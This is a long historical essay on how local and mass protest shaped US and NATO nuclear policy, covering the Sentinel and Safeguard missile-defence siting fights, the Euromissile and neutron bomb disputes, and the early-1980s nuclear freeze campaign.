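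Lyndon Johnson approved the Sentinel anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system in 1967. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had resisted earlier versions for years, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to respond by building more missiles. According to *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010), Johnson overruled him because he feared that the Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. They compromised on a "thin" defence, costing about $6 billion, against the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s.

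A thin defence hardly needed sites near cities, because Spartan had a range of about 400 miles. In *Stopping Sentinel*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) argue that the only reason to put them there was so that the Pentagon could later add Sprints and build the "thick" defence against the Soviet Union that McNamara had ruled out. The Pentagon's options paper largely supports them. It justifies the city sites by citing better protection if China's force grew and the option of "Sprint defense of the city should that become desirable". Daniel Fink, one of the two officials responsible for the choice, later said that he would never have allowed the city sites if he had foreseen the outcry.

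### Seattle, Chicago and Boston

In Seattle the Army wanted Fort Lawton, an old base inside the city that Seattle had long planned to turn into a park, so the first opponents were the mayor and residents who cared about the park. Scientists at the University of Washington then briefed them on the weapon, arguing that the Spartan missile could protect Seattle from much further away, that a base would make the city a "megaton magnet" for Soviet missiles, and that a warhead might explode by accident. By autumn 1968 the coalition included the local Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. In December the Army moved the proposed site to Bainbridge Island, a fashionable residential area, where residents also objected.

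In Chicago, scientists were the first to object. In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, was startled to read in his local paper that the Army was considering sites in the western suburbs. He belonged to a group of colleagues who had discussed the arms race over lunch for several years. They spent two weeks studying the subject and then contacted reporters, and on 15 November the city's press ran two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites in Western Suburbs". The Army had already started test drilling at five places in the area, according to *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969).

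One of the five sites was the town dump in Westchester. A woman collecting signatures there said she would rather keep the dump, which would one day become a golf course. She worried about property values as well as an explosion. Nearly 400 people attended a village meeting on 3 December, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the site. The Army had refused to send anyone, saying information about the sites was classified. At an earlier briefing, a colonel had declined "for security reasons" to say how far from Chicago the base could be without becoming less effective. The Argonne physicists told reporters afterwards that anyone could work out the distance from Spartan's published range.

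The Army next tried Libertyville, a more conservative suburb to the north, and this time sent senior officials. Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird told residents an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, admitted the system might "thicken" into a defence against Soviet missiles. The Argonne group handed out a map of the 60 square miles that an exploding warhead would flatten, and quoted a statement in the government's own handbook that accidental explosions were always possible. Village boards in the area voted against the site one after another.

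Most of these scientists worried far more about the arms race than about accidents. David Inglis, who led the lunch group, described the accident argument as a way to "wake people up". Primack and von Hippel defend this, arguing that the risk was remote but real and that residents would bear it. Their defence seems fair, although a map of the blast area doesn't show how likely a blast is.

Construction had already begun around Boston, where residents themselves led the opposition. Time reported that people in Lynnfield, Massachusetts, learned of the plan after hearing a pile driver at night. Patrick Friel, a former Army research official, estimated that more than 2,000 people attended an Army briefing in nearby Reading on 29 January 1969. Opponents brought their own panel of experts, including Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser. Friel wrote to Foster the next morning that the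 audience was extremely well informed, and that Congress might have to cancel the system if the rest of the country reacted like this.

Primack and von Hippel give the Argonne scientists the greatest credit for stopping Sentinel. In support of this view, a Pentagon study of editorials found that newspapers which had backed Sentinel began to turn against it when the Chicago protests started. But Boston's protests were just as strong with much less help from local scientists, so residents could probably have caused the Army serious trouble on their own.

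### How local objections reached Washington

The protests had their most striking effect on politicians who supported missile defence. Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, one of its staunchest advocates, helped persuade the Army to leave Fort Lawton. Thomas Pelly, a hawkish congressman from the same state, opposed the replacement site on Bainbridge Island. Everett Dirksen of Illinois, the Republican leader in the Senate, had defended Sentinel but now suggested "a cooler and more deliberate look". His fellow senator from Illinois, Charles Percy, was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week on the subject, almost all hostile. Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy and whose house was half a mile from a proposed site in Los Angeles, also expressed doubts.

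A national policy that needs a physical site, such as a missile base or, today, an AI data centre, draws local opponents who may not share the experts' reasons for opposing it. In Chicago, a physicist who feared a Soviet build-up and a neighbour who feared her house would lose value could sign the same petition. A senator who believed in missile defence could oppose one base without changing his mind about the programme. Mayors and village boards also gained some influence. They had no say over nuclear strategy, as Meyer points out, but they could hold meetings, pass resolutions and spend money on lawyers and engineers.

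The weakness of this kind of opposition is that the government can satisfy it by building somewhere else. A Chicago newspaper summed up Westchester's view in the headline "Anywhere Except Near Us".

### Nixon moves the sites

Richard Nixon became president on 20 January 1969 and ordered a review of strategic weapons the same day. On 6 February, eight days after the Reading meeting, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later wrote that they did this "in order to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 14 March Nixon announced a replacement called Safeguard, with up to 12 sites. The first two, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect fields of Minuteman missiles, which were long-range missiles the United States would use to retaliate.

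Nixon gave only strategic reasons for moving the sites away from cities. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that even a thick defence would leave 30 to 40 million Americans dead, and that building one might look to Moscow like preparation for a first strike. Protecting missiles was easier because only enough of them to guarantee retaliation had to survive. Officials made similar arguments in private. The National Security Council (1969) minutes for 5 March cover Soviet missiles, China, the budget and likely objections in Congress, but don't mention the suburbs.

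Strategy alone is still a poor explanation for the move, because the main thing that had changed was the politics. McNamara had rejected a thick defence of the cities in 1967, and the Army had put sites beside them anyway. Cost doesn't explain the move either, since the Pentagon expected both versions to need an investment of about $6 billion. The Pentagon's options paper listed "adverse domestic political reactions" as an objection to a full defence of cities. On 10 March Nixon's aide Bryce Harlow told him that Johnson's system had "no chance whatsoever" in the Senate. Nixon was also careful about presentation, and at the meeting on 5 March he told officials to say "National Command Authority" instead of "Washington, D.C."

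Local pressure is therefore a strong explanation for the change of sites. Nixon didn't want to give up a weapon without getting something from Moscow in return, so he kept the ABM and moved it away from most of the people who objected. Many of the scientists took little satisfaction in this and feared the move would make an expensive, unnecessary system politically acceptable. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) conceded within a week that the new plan was "perhaps less provocative", but went on opposing it.

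### The Senate vote of August 1969

The scientists' fear was reasonable, because the test ban had quietened the campaign against testing. But this time Congress kept the argument going. In June 1968, before the suburban protests had spread, Senator John Sherman Cooper proposed delaying money for the ABM and lost by 34 votes to 52, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* (1968). By March 1969 Harlow expected even the modified plan to lose by 58 to 42.

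Congressional committees had usually relied on the Pentagon's own experts to judge weapons. From 6 March they also heard from outside scientists, many of whom had advised earlier presidents and now criticised the missile defence system. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only 10 votes to 7. The Canadian ambassador told his government that the losing side would file a minority report against a major defence system, which most commentators could not remember happening before (University of Toronto Libraries, *30 June 1969*).

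The full Senate voted on 6 August. Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, first proposed banning both research and deployment, and lost 11 to 89. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* describes how other opponents then persuaded her to propose a second version, which would have stopped all work on Safeguard but allowed research on other ABM systems. The Senate split 50–50, which was enough to defeat the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but barred deployment, lost 49 to 51, according to Voteview.

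Primack and von Hippel conclude that the suburban revolt made the ABM a national issue and convinced politicians that Congress should make its own decision. The change since June 1968 fits that view. But a Republican had since won the presidency, and some Democrats may have found it easier to oppose his weapon. By August the plan for the first sites no longer threatened any suburb. Edmund Muskie, a Democratic senator, argued in the Congressional Record that the system was premature and would bring costs that Americans would regret. The protests better explain why the Senate debated the system than how individual senators voted.

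### The treaty of 1972

Nixon asked for more sites in 1970. The Armed Services Committee rejected four meant mainly to defend against China and approved two to protect missile fields. Cooper tried to remove $322.2 million for additional sites and lost 47 to 52, according to Voteview. Before the Senate approved the expansion, a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram from the chief American arms negotiator claiming that the expansion was essential to the talks with Moscow. In 1971 the committee also rejected a site to defend Washington. Administration officials had already worried that Washington residents would protest and that everyone else would resent special protection for politicians.

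Safeguard also had technical problems that were unrelated to the suburban protests. Nixon's science advisers thought it could not do its job, and in April 1970 its main contractor, Bell Laboratories, warned that it would contribute very little militarily. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. Spinardi, who found these warnings in Nixon's archives, concluded that the real puzzle was how Safeguard had ever won approval.

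The Soviet position also changed. Premier Alexei Kosygin had rejected limits on defensive systems in 1967, but when arms talks opened in November 1969 the Soviet delegation wanted such limits. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, finds that Soviet leaders had decided a race in ABMs was not in their interest. The reasoning was close to McNamara's. If each country relies on being able to destroy the other after an attack, a defence built by one gives the other a reason to build more missiles. When the Americans offered in 1970 to let each side defend only its capital, the Soviet Union promptly accepted, to Kissinger's annoyance.

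Nixon later claimed that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip all along, and he told Wiesner much the same in 1969. Spinardi doubts that this was his only purpose, because Nixon kept pushing to defend the population, the part of the plan most likely to antagonise Congress. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. It limited each side to 200 interceptors at two sites, one near its capital and one at a missile field. The Senate approved it by 88 to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*.

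The best evidence that public pressure contributed is Laird's statement to Congress in June 1972. He said he had gone along with the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would not authorise the full system. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, thought the 1969 debate had made Nixon more willing to trade the ABM away. The suburbs had helped to start that debate. But several years of votes, technical reports and negotiations came between the opposition in Westchester and the treaty, which would have been impossible if Soviet leaders had not changed their minds.

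James Cameron's book *The Double Game* uses declassified conversations to show three presidents struggling to reconcile their private views on the arms race with public demands (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). According to the publisher's summary on Booktopia, Kennedy and Johnson pressed on with the ABM despite their reservations because they feared that scrapping it would hurt them politically. Public support then fell abruptly. If Cameron is right, the protests mattered partly because they showed politicians that opposing an ABM system had become less politically risky.

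In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union cut the limit to one missile defence site each, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota. The Army declared it fully operational in September 1975. Within days the House voted to shut it down, after Pentagon testimony that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. By then no suburban sites were in dispute, and doubts about cost and effectiveness were enough to persuade the House.

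## Western European protest and the missiles of the 1980s

Residents of American suburbs could get a missile base moved elsewhere because their senators voted on its funding. West Europeans did not elect senators, but in the late 1970s the United States wanted to put new nuclear weapons on their territory and needed their governments' consent. Protesters in Bonn, Amsterdam and London could therefore hope to influence an American president by making it politically harder for their own leaders to consent.

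The first dispute was about the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb with less blast and more radiation than an ordinary nuclear weapon. The US Army wanted it for short-range missiles and artillery in Europe, where it would kill Soviet tank crews and do less damage to nearby towns. The *Washington Post* revealed the plan on 6 June 1977, and Jimmy Carter, then in his fifth month as president, learned about it from the newspaper. By September the bomb was a political issue across Western Europe. More than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it, and in March 1978 the Dutch parliament also opposed it.

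Carter wanted allied governments to promise to accept the enhanced radiation weapon before he built it, and they wanted him to decide first. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, used up much of his political capital persuading his own party to support it, according to ADST. On 7 April 1978, Carter deferred production and said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint (Carter 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*).

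Christopher Ford, who doubts most claims for the power of protest, accepts this one, but Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, does not. Viola argues from declassified papers that Carter saw little military use in the weapon and feared that firing it would lead to all-out nuclear war. He also found that the United States quietly began making the components in 1978. Ronald Reagan approved the complete weapon in 1981 but kept it in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. But Viola also quotes a memorandum from August 1978 in which Carter said he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed themselves to accepting it, which suggests that European resistance did matter. Carter probably had his own doubts, and allied leaders who feared their voters gave him no reason to overcome those doubts.

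The protesters' success made their next campaign harder. ADST reports that the embarrassment stiffened the Carter administration's resolve when NATO turned to longer-range missiles.

### NATO's decision of December 1979

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach almost all of Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe with a similar range. West German leaders in particular worried that the Soviet Union could threaten their country without also threatening the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet leaders hoped to intimidate the Europeans this way and weaken the alliance without a war.

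On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers made the dual-track decision. NATO (1979) announced that the United States would deploy 572 single-warhead missiles in Europe: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The alliance would also pursue arms control talks with Moscow over the same class of weapon. The new missiles on both sides became known as the Euromissiles. Burr (2009) writes that ministers meant the decision to unify the alliance, but that it contributed to the collapse of détente, the easing of superpower tension in the 1970s.

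The first missiles would not be ready until 1983, so opponents had four years to organise. Five countries were to take them (Congressional Research Service, 1983). Schmidt had insisted that West Germany must not be the only non-nuclear state on the continent to accept them, so if Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands had all refused, he could have refused too. West Germany was the only country due to receive the Pershings. This gave politicians in small countries influence out of proportion to the number of missiles they would take.

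| Country | Missiles planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | Parliament approved deployment in November 1983, and deliveries began at once |
| Britain | 160 cruise | The first arrived in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | The first became operational in 1984 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | The government delayed until March 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | The government delayed until November 1985, and none arrived before the treaty |

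### The movement

The historian E. P. Thompson and other British campaigners launched European Nuclear Disarmament, or END, with an appeal in April 1980. They wanted to free Europe of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal", and they told Moscow to remove its SS-20s and NATO to cancel its missiles. Communists were active in parts of the wider movement, and Reagan's aide Edwin Meese later called all of it Soviet-inspired and Soviet-funded. END's demand was hard to reconcile with that claim, since it would have required the Soviet Union to give up weapons it already had.

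In the Netherlands, churches led the campaign. Their Interchurch Peace Council had called since 1977 for ridding the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the Netherlands. It had hundreds of local groups and could reach Christian Democratic voters, whose party was in government, far more easily than left-wing marchers could. In Britain, a small group, mostly women, walked from Cardiff in September 1981 to Greenham Common, an air base due to receive cruise missiles, and set up a camp outside. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the base.

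The West German movement was the largest. At least 250,000 people rallied in Bonn on 10 October 1981. A few days later Reagan said he could imagine the United States and the Soviet Union using battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe without going on to attack each other's homelands. Papers Past's *Reagan repeats limited N-war is possible* records that the remark caused widespread alarm and gave the movement a new argument. On 22 October 1983, organisers estimated that more than a million West Germans took part in protests, including a human chain over 100 kilometres long. A week later, about 550,000 people gathered in The Hague, at a time when the Netherlands had 14 million people.

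Polls showed that public opinion was more mixed than the protests suggested. In early 1983 most people in Britain opposed the cruise missiles, but most also wanted Britain to keep its own nuclear weapons. In West Germany, answers varied widely with the wording of the question, and many people who disliked the missiles still wanted to stay in NATO.

In 1983, West Germany and Britain both elected governments that supported deploying the missiles. Helmut Schmidt's coalition in West Germany had fallen the previous October, mainly over the budget, although the missile dispute had weakened him within his party. In the March election, the Christian Democrats of his successor, Helmut Kohl, and their Bavarian allies won 48.8 per cent of the vote. The Social Democrats, who were turning against the missiles, won 38.2 per cent. The Greens, who had grown partly out of the protests, entered parliament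 for the first time with 5.6 per cent. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won a large majority in June. Labour, which had promised to refuse the missiles, won 27.6 per cent of the vote, its lowest share since 1918.

Unemployment mattered more than the missiles to most voters in these elections, so a majority could oppose the missiles without many people changing their vote. Thatcher also benefited from victory in the Falklands War and a split in the Labour party. The winners wanted the missiles, so the movement could influence policy only through leaders who disagreed with it. It had already had some influence on them by 1983.

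### The zero option

Reagan took office in January 1981 with little interest in the negotiating half of NATO's decision. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Reagan's national security adviser, Richard Allen, objected to European "blackmail". The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, also wanted the missiles, but he favored talks to satisfy the allies.

On 30 April Haig told the National Security Council that European leaders could not keep domestic support for the missiles unless the United States set a date for negotiations. He based this on conversations with Schmidt, Thatcher and NATO's secretary general. The Pentagon preferred to study the Soviet threat first. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that Reagan saw little difference between the two positions and agreed to aim for talks by the end of the year, with deployment continuing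 on schedule. This is the clearest case of allied governments passing public pressure on to Washington, because the minutes record the argument at the time and a decision followed the next day.

Time described the idea of trading away all the missiles on both sides as European, and marchers already carried banners reading "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence who had firmly opposed earlier arms agreements, sponsored the idea inside the administration. Under his version, known as the zero option, the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Perle included the SS-20s in Asia because they were mobile and the Soviet Union could move them west. Moscow would have to destroy hundreds of working missiles in return for the cancelled deployment of American missiles that did not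 yet exist.

Haig thought that Moscow would never accept the offer and that it would look like a cover for an arms build-up. He preferred equal, lower numbers on both sides. Perle recalled that his own superior, the defence secretary Caspar Weinberger, at first "was afraid that the Soviets would accept it", which would have prevented the American deployment.

In *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, Allen (1981) circulated an October memo that made a detailed case for the zero option, for a discussion with the president on 5 November. Its unnamed writer began by admitting that the United States would not be entering talks if NATO had not promised them in 1979. He described the alliance's plans as under attack in all five countries and said the Dutch decision to defer amounted to cancellation "in all but name". He wrote that Schmidt was under extreme pressure from his own party and that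 the demonstrations were only beginning. He warned that "the center cannot hold" unless the United States made a dramatic offer.

He also saw a danger in the talks succeeding. If Moscow offered to cut its SS-20s from 250 to 150, the allies might accept and abandon their own deployment. He thought the best way to get the missiles into Europe was a long stalemate that the public blamed on the Soviet Union for rejecting an attractive American proposal. The zero option would create that stalemate, put European critics in an awkward position, and make Reagan a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize "overnight". He added that it was also the right thing to do, because the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it needed to hit every important target in Western Europe, and only a cut to nearly zero would reduce the danger much.

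Other officials were blunter. In the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981), written on 10 November, the head of the agency's arms control staff reported general agreement that no conceivable deal was both acceptable to Moscow and in the American interest. The talks therefore had mainly political aims, which were to keep allied governments behind the missiles and to persuade the public in Europe and America that the Soviet Union was the obstacle. According to the same memo, Perle doubted that the allies would ever take the missiles and thought the planned force made little military sense. If he was right about the allies, the zero option offered to give up missiles that the United States would not have been able to deploy in Europe anyway.

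On 16 November, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 15* (1981) made the zero option the opening American position. Reagan announced it two days later in Washington, at an hour chosen to suit European audiences. He compared Soviet acceptance to the first footstep on the Moon, according to the text reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013). Thatcher told the House of Commons that she warmly welcomed the offer (Hansard, 1981). Time wrote that Reagan seemed to have outflanked the campaign for unilateral disarmament.

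That evening Richard Burt, a State Department official who had argued against Perle's version, had a drink with Mary Kaldor, one of END's founders. He told her with a chuckle that the administration had got the idea from the movement's banners. His joke is weak evidence of where the policy came from, but Reagan later wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", where thousands of people were protesting. Robert McFarlane, who later became his national security adviser, called the proposal "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism". Memoirs and interviews are often self-serving, but these two are more credible than most because the memos written in 1981 give the same reason and presidents gain little by crediting demonstrators.

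Wittner quotes two other insiders on the intention behind the zero option. Thomas Graham of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (not the political scientist who studied opinion and arms control) called it "a formula for stalemate". Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew at first hand that some of its designers expected Moscow to refuse. Reagan's motive is less certain. Time reported that he liked the proposal's simplicity, and he had long complained that earlier agreements limited weapons without reducing them. The ambassador James Goodby, in a reply to Wittner that the Wilson Center summarises, likewise said that Reagan opposed the agreements he inherited because they did not go far enough.

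The zero option only partly succeeded in co-opting the protesters. About 400,000 people marched in Amsterdam three days after the speech, and the crowds of 1983 were even larger. But the proposal let Kohl and Thatcher tell the marchers that they too wanted no missiles at all and that Moscow was refusing.

### Deployment and the treaty

The talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981 and went much as Perle's critics had predicted. In July 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Both governments rejected it. At the end of the year the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut his missiles facing Europe to 162, the number Britain and France had between them, if NATO deployed none. In March 1983 Reagan said he would accept an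 interim deal at equal numbers above zero, but he kept zero as the goal.

The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common on 14 November 1983. The West German parliament approved deployment on 22 November by 286 votes to 226, and the first Pershing parts arrived the next day. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the talks. The demonstrations shrank from 1984, and the movement seemed to most people at the time to have lost.

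Talks resumed in March 1985, just after Mikhail Gorbachev, who had his own reasons for wanting an agreement, came to power. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres worldwide. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, and each country's inspectors had monitored the other. The treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a prohibited missile.

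The INF Treaty's terms were close to the marchers' slogan and went further by covering the SS-20s in Asia and shorter-range missiles, which the marchers had rarely mentioned. But they fell far short of END's full demand, because Britain and France kept their nuclear weapons and the superpowers kept thousands of bombs, shells and sea-launched missiles in and around Europe.

### Protest or firmness

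People who credit the protesters can argue that the American government had to be pushed at each step. It didn't want talks in early 1981 and agreed to them because allied leaders said they could not keep their voters' support otherwise. It then proposed zero missiles instead of Haig's more modest plan, largely for the effect on a public that the demonstrators had alarmed, and that proposal became the treaty. Without the protests, Reagan might have offered equal ceilings, which would have left hundreds of missiles in Europe. Wittner adds that the offer trapped the administration, which had proposed zero publicly and could hardly reject it once the Soviets accepted. Several prominent Americans did have second thoughts in 1987, including Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, who feared a Europe without the missiles, but it is less clear that Reagan wanted to back out.

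Supporters of NATO's policy point out that governments refused the movement's main demand, which was to stop the deployment. The European Leadership Network's *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (2019) describes the 1979 decision as widely seen as a triumph of alliance solidarity despite intense public opposition, and treats the elimination of the missiles eight years later as further proof of its success. The October memo contains the reasoning behind this view. Its author wrote that nobody could expect Moscow to trade deployed missiles for "paper airplanes", and that the Soviet Union would dismantle its weapons only if it believed the American ones were coming. He cited the Safeguard dispute as a precedent, because Nixon's supporters had won over Congress by arguing that a real missile defence programme would strengthen the American position in talks. Soviet behaviour before deployment fits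 this argument. Andropov's offer would have left the Soviet Union with 162 missiles and NATO with none, so if the protests had forced NATO to cancel in 1983, Moscow would have had little reason to go lower.

The main weakness in that argument is the timing. The Soviet Union walked out of talks when deployment began in 1983, and agreed to eliminate the missiles only four years later, under a different leader. The missiles gave Gorbachev something to trade for, but they don't explain why he was willing to give up so much more than he got. The argument that protest deserves the credit has a timing problem too. NATO offered talks in its 1979 communiqué, nearly two years before the Bonn rally of October 1981, so the mass protests of the 1980s can't have been the origin of the negotiations. But NATO made that offer after governments had learned from the neutron bomb dispute how much political damage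 an unpopular weapon could do them, and without later pressure Reagan might well have let the offer lapse.

The evidence that protest influenced policy is strongest for the American decisions of 1981, because Haig's report, the October memo and the CIA's summary all record officials reacting to European opinion before the result was known. The evidence is weaker for the treaty, which also required the deployed missiles and a Soviet leader willing to accept an offer that many of its sponsors had expected the Soviets to refuse. The marchers had asked for this offer, but the officials who made it mostly intended it to defeat the protest movement. Those officials then deployed the missiles over the marchers' objections, which probably made the Soviet concessions easier to obtain.

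## The nuclear freeze campaign and the Reagan administration, 1980 to 1984

While West Europeans tried to keep new missiles off their soil, an American campaign asked both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher in Massachusetts, and three peace groups published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and on the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Each country would keep its existing weapons, and cuts could come later.

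The United States had proposed a partial freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, but the Soviet Union refused because it was behind. By 1980 the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt looked fairer. Forsberg thought it was also urgent, because the next generation of missiles would be better at destroying the other side's missiles before launch, giving each government a reason to fire first in a crisis.

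American peace groups were already calling on the United States to stop building weapons on its own. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, recounts how Forsberg told a meeting of activists in December 1979 that most Americans would agree with them if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too. A two-sided demand was hard to dismiss as surrender, and people could support it without knowing anything about missile accuracy. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, argues that the freeze turned a specialist subject into one on which any citizen could have an opinion. (Cortright ran SANE, the old test-ban group, in the 1980s, so he is judging a movement he helped to lead.)

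According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Forsberg's version would have stopped the production of plutonium and uranium for weapons, the assembly of warheads and the testing of missiles, but allowed each side to maintain and replace what it already had. If inspectors could not check aircraft that could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, the freeze would cover only their warheads. Some supporters of earlier arms treaties thought these details, which voters did not decide on the ballot, would take years to negotiate.

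### From town meetings to Congress

Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, planned to win over peace organisations, then major interest groups, then the wider public, before entering electoral politics, but activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped collect 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. The freeze won 59 per cent of the vote and carried 59 of the 62 towns. The historian Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that it passed in 30 of the 33 communities in the area that Ronald Reagan won the same day.

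Reagan's first year in office made the campaign much larger. He planned to raise defence spending by about 9 per cent a year while cutting 83 social programmes. His officials spoke of fighting and surviving a nuclear war, and told cities to plan for mass evacuation. In September 1981, Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans thought nuclear war was a real possibility. The campaign put its headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country, and turned down offers of space from peace groups on the East Coast. By the end of the year it had activists in 43 states.

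In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. In April, people in 650 communities attended talks, films and vigils during Ground Zero Week, an educational event organised by Roger Molander, a former National Security Council official. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people gathered in New York for the largest political rally the country had seen. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the American electorate. It passed in nine of the states, losing only in Arizona, and in all but three of the other places.

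An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74 per cent in favour of a verifiable two-sided freeze and 18 per cent against. Five polls in 1983 gave almost the same result on average. But in a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign, so many of those who supported the freeze may have done so only when a pollster described it to them. Californians approved the freeze by 52 per cent to 48, but on the same day they elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate over Governor Jerry Brown, who supported it. This also suggests that the issue was not a high priority for many voters. Campaigners claimed that the freeze had gained them 20 to 30 seats in the House of Representatives in the midterm elections, but unemployment above 10 per cent is a simpler explanation for most of those gains.

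Congress had taken up the issue earlier than Forsberg intended. On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution calling on the two countries to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. Even if it had passed both chambers, it would not have bound the president. On 5 August, after heavy White House lobbying, the House rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202. The new House approved an amended version on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. The Senate, which had a Republican majority, set the proposal aside that October by 58 to 40.

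### Inside the White House

The White House was slow to notice the campaign and until the end of 1981 worried more about protesters in Europe, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. On 31 March 1982 Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority". The remark alarmed people who thought a president should not announce that his country was weaker, and the State Department quickly said he had been talking about trends. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reports that the White House helped draft a rival Senate resolution, sponsored by Henry Jackson and John Warner, under which both countries would cut their nuclear forces to equal, lower levels before freezing them.

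By then much of the White House was dealing with the freeze campaign. A Reagan Library (2021) guide to its records lists freeze files from the offices for legislative affairs, media relations, policy development and several others. In April William Clark, the national security adviser, called the freeze perhaps the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson, 2011) quotes another of Clark's memos, in which he urged colleagues to present Reagan as a peacemaker and warned them against making enemies of Molander, the evangelist Billy Graham, 40 Catholic bishops or "the Mayor of Pella, Iowa".

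Red Cavaney, who worked in the White House office for relations with outside groups, gave similar advice on 16 April. He thought it would be very hard to neutralise the movement completely, and suggested reducing its intensity without mocking people whose beliefs might be moral ones. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, went further, arguing in writing that unless the administration adopted the language of a freeze, it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement".

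Reagan's public language changed in the same weeks. "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," he said in a radio address on 17 April, and he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you" (Reagan Library (1982)). Cavaney's memo was only a day old, so it probably did not produce the speech, but the two took the same approach. Reagan agreed with the protesters about the danger and offered his own policy as the remedy.

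That policy included the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, or START, on long-range weapons. Reagan's administration had promised such talks in 1981 but had not started them. On 31 May 1982, Reagan announced that they would open in June, and he pledged not to undercut SALT II, an unratified treaty he had condemned. Domestic pressure probably affected the timing, but the American terms remained demanding. They required the largest cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested "STALL" as a better acronym. This fits Knopf's finding that protest can put talks on the agenda but has little influence on their terms.

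In public, the administration did not keep to Clark's advice to avoid making enemies. Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, led a group drawn from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told its members to speak against the freeze around the country. Elizabeth Dole's office ran a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" before the state's September referendum. A White House file also contains a statement by a local committee opposing the measure (Reagan Library). At the time, the administration denied campaigning against the referendums.

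In October Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of the freeze, and on 11 November he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. Clark then sent him a memo titled *Soviet Influence in the Freeze Movement*. Reagan cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee, but the committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that Moscow directed the movement. An FBI report released in March 1983 supported the chairman. Reagan had also said that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev was the first to propose the freeze, in February 1981, but Forsberg's paper had come out ten months earlier.

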